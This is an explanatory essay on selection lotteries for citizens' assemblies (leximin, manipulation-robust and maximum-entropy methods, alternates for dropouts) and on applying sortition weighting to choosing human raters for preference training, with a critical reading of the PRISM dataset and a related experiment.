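*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual acceptance rate for invitations at between 2% and 5%, and some groups accept far more often than others, so the lottery has a large imbalance to correct.

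Even inviting people at random can be difficult. In Germany, municipalities hold the address registers, so organisers draw municipalities first and then residents. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) explains why organisers can't simply copy survey companies, which draw municipalities in proportion to their population. If a village is too small to supply its share of respondents, a survey company can count each villager more than once. An assembly can't do this because each villager can fill only one seat.

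### Unequal chances that even out

Suppose organisers invite 200 graduates and 200 non-graduates in a town where each group is half the population. Eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for an assembly of four. A plain draw from the ten volunteers would seat 3.2 graduates on average, and a third of the time it would seat only graduates. Quotas of two seats for each group prevent this.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
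|---|---|---|
| Invited | 200 | 200 |
| Volunteered | 8 | 2 |
| Seats | 2 | 2 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 25% | 100% |
| An invited person's chance of a seat | 1% | 1% |

A volunteer's chance of a seat is their selection probability. The graduates who volunteered might complain that theirs is only a quarter of the non-graduates'. But graduates were four times as likely to volunteer, and the two differences cancel out. For any group,

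(volunteers / invited) × (seats / volunteers) = seats / invited,

so the number of volunteers drops out.

The 1% is an average across each group. Once invited, a graduate who would accept any invitation has a 25% chance of a seat, and one who would never accept has none. Quotas on education therefore correct for differences in willingness to accept between graduates and non-graduates, but not among graduates.

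### When every volunteer is an enthusiast

Now suppose that 40 of the 200 people invited in each group are AI enthusiasts, and that all ten volunteers are among them. Every number in the table stays the same. The assembly still meets its quotas exactly, with two graduates and two non-graduates, but all four members are enthusiasts, although enthusiasts make up only a fifth of the town. An invited enthusiast had a 5% chance of a seat, and the other invitees had no chance.

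A quota allowing only one enthusiast would address the right trait, but the organisers couldn't fill the other seats because everyone in the pool is an enthusiast. They would have to send more letters or find another way to interest people who don't care about AI.

Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, had a milder version of this problem. Its organisers reached about 60,000 people, and roughly 1,700 volunteered for 110 seats. Only four volunteers said they were not at all concerned about climate change, though a proportional share for that group would have been 6.5 seats. That means about one unconcerned person in 900 volunteered, compared with one in 35 overall. At that rate, the organisers would have needed to reach nearly 100,000 people to fill the group's seats, and every unconcerned volunteer would have been selected without a lottery. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that the organisers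 should have invited many more people.

### Leximin

Quotas on several traits at once are much harder to meet. Organisers used to rely on greedy methods, which add one person at a time, choosing at random among those who seem unlikely to break a quota later. These methods usually find an assembly that meets the quotas, but without controlling each volunteer's chance of selection.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, reversed the procedure by setting the probabilities before drawing the assembly. Their method, leximin, gives each assembly that meets all the quotas a probability of being drawn. A volunteer's selection probability is the sum of the probabilities of the assemblies that include them. Leximin makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it raises the next lowest as far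 as it can, and so on.

For example, take a pool of four young graduates, two older graduates, two young non-graduates and one older non-graduate. The quotas for the two seats require one graduate and one non-graduate, and one young and one older member. The older non-graduate can serve only with a young graduate, which allows four pairs. An older graduate can serve only with a young non-graduate, which allows four more.

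Let t be the chance that the older non-graduate gets a seat. Each young graduate then has a chance of t/4, and each of the other four people has a chance of (1 − t)/2. The lowest chance is as large as possible when these two chances are equal, at t = 2/3. The older non-graduate then has a 67% chance of a seat, and each of the other eight people has a 17% chance.

Real pools allow far too many assemblies to list, so the software starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the assembly that seems likely to improve the lottery most, and repeats this until no further assembly would help. The final lottery is provably as fair as one worked out over every possible assembly. On a laptop, this took between one second and 67 minutes.

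Flanigan and colleagues compared leximin with a widely used greedy method on ten real pools from six organisations in Europe and North America. In nine of them, the greedy method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In one pool, 312 people volunteered for 35 seats, so the average chance was 11.2%. The greedy method gave at least one of them a chance of 0.32% or less, while leximin gave everyone at least 6.7%. In a typical pool, nearly half the volunteers had a lower chance under the greedy method than anyone had under leximin.

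The people whom the greedy method almost never picked tended to have several traits that were overrepresented in the pool. Such people volunteer more often, which justified a low selection probability in the four-seat example, but it can't justify probabilities as low as the greedy method produced. In the typical pool, the unluckiest volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for that, people like them would have to volunteer a hundred times as often as everybody else, which is impossible when 2% to 5% of people volunteer on average.

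Leximin spread quickly, and by June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used it more than 40 times. Leximin also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted the result into a numbered list of 1,000 possible assemblies and picked a number with lottery machines. Volunteers could check their own chances beforehand by counting how many of the 1,000 included them.

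Leximin makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, but this can make the public's chances less equal. Suppose the quotas in the four-seat example had allowed one to three members from each group. Leximin would then have seated three graduates and one non-graduate, because that brings the volunteers' chances closest together, at 37.5% for graduates and 50% for non-graduates. An invited graduate would have been three times as likely to get a seat as an invited non-graduate. Organisers usually set much narrower quotas than this, which limits the imbalance, but only for traits that have a quota.

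### Estimating each person's chance of volunteering

The method that Flanigan and colleagues had proposed in 2020 aims at equal chances for the whole public. Let qᵢ be the probability that person i volunteers if invited. If the lottery picks volunteers in proportion to 1/qᵢ, a person who was half as likely to volunteer is twice as likely to get a seat, and the two effects cancel. For an assembly of k people, the selection probability is

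πᵢ = k × (1/qᵢ) / Σ(1/qⱼ),

where the sum covers everyone in the pool. In the four-seat example, 1/q is 25 for graduates and 100 for non-graduates, and the sum is 8 × 25 + 2 × 100 = 400. The formula gives 4 × 25/400 = 25% and 4 × 100/400 = 100%, the same as the quotas did. Its advantage appears when there are many traits, because it also corrects for combinations, such as young women without degrees, that quotas on single traits don't protect.

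Organisers can't observe q because they know the traits of the people who volunteered but not of those who ignored the letter. To fill this gap, the method uses the overall share of invited people who volunteered and a survey that records the same traits for a representative sample of the population. People with a trait that is common among the volunteers but rare in the survey must have volunteered at a high rate.

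The estimate also needs a model of how traits combine. Flanigan and colleagues assume that a person's probability of volunteering is the product of one factor for each trait and one for everything else. They applied the model to Climate Assembly UK, using the European Social Survey for comparison, and found that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. The least willing type of person in the pool had an estimated 0.78% chance of volunteering.

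As the number of invitations per seat grows, each person in the population is mathematically guaranteed a chance of joining the assembly that is at least very close to an equal share. The strength of this guarantee depends on how many volunteers there would be per seat if everyone were as reluctant as the least willing person. For Climate Assembly UK the figure was about 4.25, which is too low to ensure much about the assembly's make-up. In theory, a group entitled to 20 seats could have received anything from 5 to 35, but in practice the lottery never put any group more than five seats from its proportional share.

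In a simulated population of 60 million, the method gave everyone close to an equal chance of selection, while a greedy method gave chances ranging from less than half to 1.3 times an equal share. However, the simulation assumed the estimated probabilities of volunteering were correct, so it tested the lottery but not those estimates.

The method's weak point is its estimates of how likely people are to volunteer, which assume that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to do so. With the ten enthusiasts, it would estimate that 4% of graduates and 1% of non-graduates volunteer, and the panel would still include four enthusiasts, as it did under the quotas. For the same reason, weighting the Moral Machine's players to match the census did not correct for their taste for dilemmas. The method could correct for enthusiasm about AI if organisers recorded it, a survey measured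 it in the public, and some unenthusiastic people volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues left concern about climate change out of their main analysis because so few unconcerned people had volunteered.

The method has the unusual strength of compensating for invitations that miss a group. Members of that group are scarce in the pool, so the software estimates that they have a low probability of volunteering and raises their chance of a seat. Even so, organisations adopted leximin instead, and Flanigan and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the earlier method's assumptions didn't fit current practice.

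### When lying pays

A quota on attitudes to AI could keep enthusiasts from filling an assembly, but it also gives volunteers a reason to lie about their attitudes, and organisers can't check their answers.

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assembly of ten on climate policy. A fifth of the public is less concerned about the climate, so that group gets two seats. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less so. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly has an 8/96 chance of selection, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned joins a group of five competing for two seats and has a 40% chance. If the lie succeeds, the assembly has nine more concerned members while its records show eight.

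No lottery can remove this temptation entirely, because it comes from the unequal chances that the quotas require, but leximin can make it much worse. Suppose half of an assembly must be graduates and half must be worried about AI. Both quotas can be met only if the assembly has as many unworried graduates as worried non-graduates. If the pool has plenty of unworried graduates but no worried non-graduates, none of those graduates can get a seat. If one of them then falsely claims to be a worried non-graduate, the others become eligible, but only one at a time and only alongside the liar. Leximin raises the lowest chances as far as possible, so it puts the liar in every assembly, and a larger pool would make no difference.

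Flanigan and colleagues propose penalising high selection probabilities. Their lotteries raise each volunteer's distance from the average chance of selection to a power p, then minimise the total. The larger p is, the more the highest probabilities dominate the total, and in the limit the lottery makes the highest one as low as possible. Under mild conditions on the pool, the most a volunteer can gain by lying shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1−1/p), where n is the number of volunteers. Quadrupling the pool halves this bound when p is 2 and cuts it to about a quarter when p is very large. The latter is the best rate any such lottery can achieve.

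The test used eight real pools, enlarged by copying the volunteers until there were at least 100 per seat. One simulated liar claimed the most underrepresented value of every trait. In the enlarged pools, this lie still worked very well against leximin, but the gains from it fell quickly under the new lotteries. However, in all eight pools the new lotteries gave at least one honest volunteer no chance of being selected.

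Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, therefore penalise both extremes. Their method, Goldilocks, minimises

highest / average + average / lowest,

where all three are selection probabilities. The pool of nine volunteers shows how the methods differ.

| | Each young graduate | Each older graduate or young non-graduate | The older non-graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
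| Leximin | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Lowest possible maximum | 8% | 33% | 33% |
| Goldilocks | 11% | 28% | 44% |

The average is 22%, so under Goldilocks the luckiest person has twice the average chance and the unluckiest have half.

Goldilocks came within 10% of both the best possible minimum and the best possible maximum selection probability in seven of the nine real pools. In the hardest pool, leximin's highest probability was 3.5 times the lowest achievable maximum, compared with 1.4 times for Goldilocks. The choice of method matters less when quotas are very tight. In four of the nine pools, the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat under any lottery.

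No one knows how often volunteers lie. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that some people, usually acting alone, had falsely claimed to belong to marginalised groups when the claim was hard to check. Bogus respondents in Pew's survey seem to have done something similar by saying they were young or Hispanic.

Organisers can also weaken the incentive by recruiting a larger pool or by dropping quotas on the traits that most affect volunteering. A larger pool is the better choice for an assembly on AI, because without a quota on attitudes, enthusiasts could again be over-represented.

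### Choosing alternates before anyone drops out

An assembly that is balanced when the lottery selects it can lose that balance if people drop out before it meets. In *Alternates, Assemble!*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined who dropped out of 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. These are often the people quotas are most needed to include.

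Many organisers keep alternates on standby, but they have to choose them before they know who will leave. Some draw a complete duplicate assembly, which is expensive and ignores differences in dropout rates. Suppose an assembly has 30 graduates, each with a 10% chance of dropping out, and 10 non-graduates, each with a 30% chance, and the organisers have eight alternates. If they choose six graduates and two non-graduates to match the assembly's make-up, they have a 63% chance of running short of at least one group. With four of each, the chance falls to 30%.

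Real assemblies have quotas on many traits, so the best mix of alternates is much harder to find. Assos and colleagues use past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of leaving, then simulate many sets of dropouts. Their software looks for the alternates who would bring the assembly closest to its quotas on average, assuming the organisers pick the best replacements from among them each time. On data from real assemblies, this method kept the membership more representative than the usual rules of thumb did, and needed fewer alternates.

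The simulations assume that members drop out independently. A snowstorm or a badly worded email could keep many of them away at once, and dropout estimates from past assemblies may not suit a new topic. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) raises these objections and adds that the alternates method often guarantees some volunteers' selection, which restores the incentive to lie.

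Their own lottery picks an assembly designed to withstand dropouts, without a separate list of alternates. Organisers supply estimated dropout rates and say how far off these might be. The software then guards against the most damaging pattern of dropouts within that margin, including patterns in which people leave together. Organisers can also set a minimum and a maximum for everyone's selection probability. The software first solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of people, then rounds to whole people, so the final assembly is only close to the best possible.

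In tests on real pools, Gambhir and colleagues found that preparing for much larger errors than actually occur tends to do more harm than preparing for errors that are too small. An organiser with decent records of past dropouts should therefore allow for only modest errors in them. In the same tests, forcing selection probabilities closer together raised the expected departure from the quotas roughly in proportion.

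### As random as the quotas allow

Leximin does not determine a single lottery, because different lotteries can give everyone the same selection probability. In the pool of nine, a lottery could make each older graduate equally likely to serve with either young non-graduate, or it could always pair the first older graduate with the first young non-graduate and the second with the second. Everyone's chance is 17% either way, but under the fixed pairing some people can never serve together. Leximin's software tends to produce lotteries of this restricted kind because it stops as soon as it has enough assemblies to make the chances fair.

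*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) takes the opposite aim and presents MaxEntropy, a method that makes every assembly that meets the quotas equally likely. Redrawing the whole assembly at random until one meets the quotas would give the same result, but would take far too long in practice. The software instead counts how many valid assemblies each choice leaves open. If some quotas are too complicated to include in the count, it applies them by rejecting assemblies that break them. With quotas on education alone, MaxEntropy is the same as the simple draw in the four-seat example. In the pool of nine, it gives each young graduate a 12.5% chance of selection, the older non-graduate 50%, and everyone else 25%.

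In tests on 86 real lotteries, mainly from organisations in Britain, Canada and Australia, MaxEntropy produced an assembly in 78. The eight failures all had quotas on at least eight traits. MaxEntropy is less fair to individual volunteers than leximin. In the 47 pools that every method could handle, its lowest selection probability averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% for leximin and 2.1% for the old greedy method. But under much the same assumptions as the 2024 analysis of lying, the most a volunteer can gain by lying under MaxEntropy shrinks at the best achievable rate as the pool grows.

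A variant called FairMaxEntropy is designed to match leximin's selection probabilities and otherwise make the lottery as random as possible. It is slower and handled only 48 of the 86 lotteries. Where de Azevedo and Gölz could compare the two, its assemblies contained about 10% more distinct combinations of traits than ordinary leximin's. Since both methods are meant to give each person the same chance of selection, leximin's lack of variety seems to come from its software and not from its definition of fairness. De Azevedo and Gölz plan to offer MaxEntropy on Panelot, a free website that already runs leximin.

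Their most relevant test for an assembly on AI concerns traits for which nobody thought to set quotas. They removed the quotas for one trait at a time, ran each lottery, and checked how often the assembly met the missing quotas by chance. Ordinary leximin often could not meet them, even when suitable assemblies existed, because none of those assemblies was among the few it could select. MaxEntropy and FairMaxEntropy did better.

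A selection lottery helps only if the pool of volunteers includes the kinds of people the panel needs. From the pool of ten enthusiasts, any of these lotteries would seat four enthusiasts. MaxEntropy is as close to a plain draw from the volunteers as the quotas permit, so it tends to reproduce any bias the quotas don't cover.

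## People who rate model answers: the PRISM pool and sortition-weighted training

AI developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more answers like the ones those people chose. Raters have a more direct influence than members of a citizens' assembly, because their choices change the model without an official first having to accept a recommendation. But they are self-selected too, since they are people who signed up for this kind of work. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a selection lottery can make the ratings more representative. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.)

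### From a choice to a change in the model

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. In the training method that Sana and colleagues used, direct preference optimisation, each comparison carries a penalty of

−log σ(m),

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and converts 0 into one half. The margin m measures how much more training has raised the probability of the answer the rater chose than that of the answer the rater rejected. The penalty is close to zero when m is large and grows when m is negative, so reducing the total penalty makes the chosen answers more likely.

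Suppose raters often have to choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and a share s of all comparisons favours the blunt one. If m now stands for how far training has moved the model towards bluntness, the average penalty is

−s log σ(m) − (1 − s) log(1 − σ(m)),

which is smallest when σ(m) = s. The model therefore comes to reflect the share of comparisons, which can differ from the share of people. If nine raters prefer blunt answers and make ten comparisons each, while a tenth rater prefers gentle answers and makes 90, the comparisons split evenly. Training leaves the model where it started, although nine people in ten wanted it blunter.

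Developers can correct this by averaging each rater's penalties first and then averaging across raters. In the example, s rises from 50% to 90%. Without that step, people who have more time to rate, or who need the money more, have more say over how the model behaves.

### Forty contractors, and who rates now

The first groups of raters were small. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, with 40 contractors. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collects what OpenAI and others had reported about such groups. Of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's questions about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. More of them lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh than in the United States. In a 2022 Anthropic project, 28 US-based raters supplied more than 80% of the feedback.

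*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that they had matched the model to "a specific human reference group for a specific application". They didn't claim that the contractors represented everyone, and they acknowledged that the model reflected their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

It is hard to find out who rates today's models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information that a company could publish, and the average score was 41. Three of the 100 items concern the people who produce training data, including raters. The first covers where the company gets this data, the second covers the instructions it gives the workers, and the third covers the workers' pay, protections and location.

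Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for disclosing its instructions and zero for disclosing workers' pay, location and protections. Other companies also tend to score poorly on disclosing how they acquire data, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). To get full marks on these items, a company would have to disclose where its workers live, but not their age, education or politics, so outsiders could not use the index to judge whether raters resemble the public.

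### How PRISM found its raters

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to include a wider range of people and to record who gave each rating. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through the survey site Prolific. Participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and most then held six conversations with language models on topics they chose. For four of the six, the researchers asked them to choose something that mattered to them or that people in their country disagreed about. At the start of each conversation, up to four of the study's 21 models answered, and the participant scored each answer on a slider. The task took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

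Participants had to be fluent in English and living in the country where they were born. About 69% of the Prolific members who met both conditions were in the United States or Britain, and all of those in Africa were in South Africa. The researchers therefore set a separate limit for each country, which reduced the American and British share of the final group to 48%.

The group was still younger and better educated than most populations. Half of the participants were under 35 and only 7% were 65 or older. About 65% were white, 59% had a degree, and 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. Only one in ten was not at all familiar with such models.

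For the United States and Britain, Kirk and colleagues bought samples that Prolific matches to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. When a group is slow to fill its places, Prolific gives them to other groups, and the American sample ended up with too many white and middle-aged people. To correct this, the researchers dropped people from over-represented combinations of traits, which left 230 Americans. They couldn't fill gaps such as the absence of Asian women aged 45 to 54.

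They also tested how much the choice of raters matters by letting different groups pick their favourite model and calculating how well it suited other participants. Models chosen only by American men tended to suit the American sample as a whole less well than models chosen by a mixed group of the same size. When 100 white Americans chose, the average American participant was slightly more satisfied than when a mixed group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were less satisfied. A representative group of raters therefore doesn't always produce the highest average satisfaction, and a higher average can hide worse results for some groups.

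No choice of raters could have pleased everyone. Even the model that suited Americans best had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four shown.

### Drawing raters by lottery

Sana and colleagues treated the people in PRISM as a volunteer pool. They excluded those who had only filled in the questionnaire, which left 1,394 raters and 57,750 comparisons. They set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status to match American adults. Each category had to be within a tenth of its target, so a group that makes up 20% of adults would get between 18% and 22% of the places. The largest group that could meet all the quotas had 145 members, and they drew one such group with leximin, the lottery that keeps the lowest selection probabilities as high as possible.

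They then trained two versions of each model. The first learned only from the 145 people in the drawn group, S. If Lᵢ is rater i's average penalty over all of their comparisons, training reduces

L(drawn group) = (1/145) × Σ Lᵢ, summed over the raters in S.

The second version kept everyone and weighted each rater by πᵢ, their selection probability in the same lottery:

L(weighted pool) = Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ, summed over all 1,394 raters.

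The two formulas are equal on average over all the groups the lottery might draw. Rater i contributes Lᵢ/145 to the first formula if drawn and nothing otherwise. The chance of being drawn is πᵢ, so the average contribution is πᵢLᵢ/145, and these contributions add up to Σ πᵢLᵢ/145. Every possible group has 145 members, so the selection probabilities add up to 145 and this sum equals the second formula.

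In the earlier pool of nine volunteers, leximin gave the older non-graduate a two-thirds chance of one of the two seats. In a weighted pool, that person would supply a third of the training signal every time. In a drawn group, they would supply half the signal two-thirds of the time and none otherwise, which also averages a third.

The weighted pool also meets the quotas, because any trait's share of the total weight equals its average share of the seats, and every possible group meets the quotas. Weighting avoids the chance variation of drawing a single group and uses ten times as much data.

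### The test

The models were versions of Meta's publicly downloadable Llama with roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues started from versions that had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, so that earlier preference training would not distort the result. For comparison, they trained some versions on the whole pool without weights and others on PRISM's corrected American sample.

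They judged the five models against the 75 principles from Anthropic's experiment with public rule-writing. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the models' answers to each question by how well they followed the principle. It did this five times for each question, with the answers in a new random order each time.

The table below shows the results for the largest models. The last column shows how many of the other four models' answers ranked below that model's, on average, so a model no better or worse than the rest would score 2.

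| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn group | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Whole pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the drawn group's model beat the unweighted pool's model 61.8% of the time, and the weighted pool's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. The gap between the weighted and unweighted pools doubled from the smallest size to the largest, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the largest came from a different generation of Llama.

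### Why the drawn group beat the weighted pool

The drawn group's advantage was much larger than the weighted pool's, even though both give each kind of person the same influence on average. The drawn group's advantage must therefore come partly from something other than a representative mix of raters.

The result could be luck. The two formulas are equal only on average over many draws, and Sana and colleagues drew one group. Their margins of error, about one and a half points either way, cover variation in the questions and in the judge's rankings but not in the choice of these 145 people. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the groups' preferences among the ten most popular models varied so much that no clear favourite emerged. Finding the same order at three model sizes adds little reassurance if all three models learned from the same 145 people.

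The amount of repetition also differed, because the researchers reused comparisons in the smaller sets to give every model the same number of training steps. The drawn group's model saw each of its comparisons about 20 times. The four trained models rank in the order of how often they saw their data, except that the two trained on versions of the whole pool saw theirs equally often. Repetition may have helped the models learn to hold a conversation, which they couldn't do well at the start, and a judge could reward that regardless of what the raters valued.

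Sana and colleagues partly addressed this. They found that training had changed the two models trained on small sets more than the others. They then retrained those two for fewer steps, until the changes were about as large as in the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only a little. But the retrained models had still seen each comparison about 12 and 7 times, compared with twice for the whole pool, so most of the repetition remained.

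A smaller part of the gap may come from how the software applied the weights. It processes about 33 comparisons at a time and divides by the total weight of each batch. A comparison with ten times the weight of each of the 32 others then gets 24% of the batch's influence, compared with 3% for each comparison in an equally weighted batch. The heavier comparison therefore has about eight times the influence instead of ten, which moves the weighted pool back towards the unweighted one.

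The drawn group beat PRISM's American sample 57.6% of the time, and Sana and colleagues offer a different explanation for at least that result. Leximin keeps people with rare combinations of traits from having almost no chance of selection, and it gives people with identical traits equal chances. But these properties describe the lottery before the draw, and the single group it produced could still have missed any rare combination that had no quota of its own.

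The comparison with the American sample is surprising for another reason. Only 56 of the 145 raters in the drawn group lived in the United States, and 27 lived in Britain, because the quotas covered seven traits but not country of residence. A married Christian graduate from Chile could fill an American's place. Where people live affects their ratings. In PRISM, one of Google's models ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans. If matching the American public were what counted, the 230 Americans should have had an advantage on principles that Americans wrote.

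Comparing the weighted pool with the unweighted one is the fairer test, because both models were trained on the same comparisons equally often and training changed them by similar amounts. But the two differ in more than demographics, because Sana and colleagues averaged each rater's penalties before weighting them and trained the unweighted version on all the comparisons without this averaging. Some of the two-point advantage may therefore come from counting each rater equally, which requires no information about traits.

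A two-point advantage could also reflect the judge's biases. Across all the models, GPT-5.2 chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably consider this tendency too weak to explain their overall ranking, but it is stronger than the preference for the weighted pool. The judge was consistent when it ranked the same answers five times, but people might have ranked them differently.

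Representativeness can make little difference when answers are judged against these 75 principles. All of them had passed a test of broad consensus, so few can have been rejected by a large part of the sample. If nearly everyone wants objective and accessible answers, it matters little who does the rating. A small advantage for the weighted pool is about what one would expect on such a test, and a large one for the drawn group is harder to attribute to its demographic mix. The participants were also screened for interest in AI, which made them less representative of the public than Sana and colleagues suggest.

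A better experiment would draw, say, ten groups of 145 with the quotas and ten without, and train one model on each group for the same number of steps. If the models trained on groups with quotas usually did better, the quotas would be the likely reason, since all the models would repeat their training data equally often and the differences within each set of ten would show how much results vary by chance. Adding questions on which Americans disagree, and having people judge the answers, would let the experiment test whose values the models had learned.

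### How well traits predict a rater's judgement

As with the Moral Machine, weighting changes a result only to the extent that the rebalanced groups answer differently. Suppose 60% of older people and 50% of younger people prefer the shorter of two answers. If older people are 10% of raters but 25% of the public, weighting more than doubles their share of the sample but raises support for the shorter answer only from 51% to 52.5%.

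Age seems to matter most for general preferences between models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to talk to two unnamed models at once and choose the better one. A model's rank among the 28 in the study differed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups and the population as a whole. The difference was 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older group.

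These shifts look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move a model several places. If 51% of young people and 49% of old people prefer model A to model B, the two groups rank the models in opposite orders, yet knowing someone's age would hardly help predict their choice. The researchers also work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to people with particular traits. Still, if they are right about age, pools like PRISM's are weakest on a trait that matters, because older people are among the hardest to recruit online.

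Raters' traits can matter a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyses how people labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in the labels. Raters' gender and age had no significant effect, but their ethnicity did. The odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white rater, and a Latino rater's odds were about half a white rater's.

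These findings are compatible because the effect of ethnicity depends on how clear the case is. If a white rater has an even chance of calling a tweet sexist, the odds imply a chance of about 85% for a comparable Black rater and 32% for a Latino one. If a white rater's chance is 1%, a Black rater's is only about 5%. The mix of raters therefore decides many borderline cases and few obvious ones. The 92% figure mostly reflects how different the tweets were, while weighting affects disagreement between people who read the same tweet, so the figure doesn't show that weighting is pointless.

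Much of that disagreement is between individuals rather than groups. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that individuals often differ more than demographic groups do. It also cites work in which the difficulty of a text and the sensitivity of the rater explained more than demographics did. In PRISM, for example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked models whether God exists, or something very close to it. Across clusters of near-identical questions like this one, people still differed in which answers they liked.

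*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) provides the clearest case of agreement between groups. In the study, 550 raters chose the better of two ways to act in everyday situations, and every demographic group favoured actions that displayed a given trait about equally often. This is limited evidence of agreement, because two groups can favour such actions equally often overall and still disagree about when they are appropriate.

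When raters choose their own topics, as they did in PRISM, weighting also changes which topics the model learns about. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones, and that women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did. Giving older people more weight would train the model more on elections, even if they judged every answer the same way younger people do.

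These differences may show up less in the ratings of commercial raters. Peter and Devlin cite research on data workers who, under pressure from heavy workloads and strict quality checks, put what they believed the client wanted before their own views. PRISM's participants had no instructions about what made an answer good. If a company gives its raters a detailed rulebook, recruiting a more representative group may change the ratings very little, and the people who wrote the rulebook will have more influence than the raters.

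Representative raters can also be uninformed. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. They suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal these qualities. Rational ignorance could also explain the ties, because a rater can tell immediately which answer is more pleasant to read but would have to look up a medical claim to know which answer was safe to follow.

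Weighting can also magnify the error when a rater clicks carelessly or lies about belonging to a scarce group. The average rater in PRISM had a 10% chance of selection, so someone certain to be selected would count almost ten times as much as the average. Weighting by a trait is still worthwhile if the trait strongly affects ratings, but otherwise it makes the result less precise and no more representative.

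The lottery could also use traits that aren't in the census. PRISM recorded how familiar each person was with language models, and 156 participants said they weren't familiar with them at all. A developer could set a quota for such people based on their share in a survey of the public. Like a quota for concern about the climate in a citizens' assembly, this would work only if enough of them had volunteered, and few people with no interest in chatbots sign up to spend 70 minutes talking to them.
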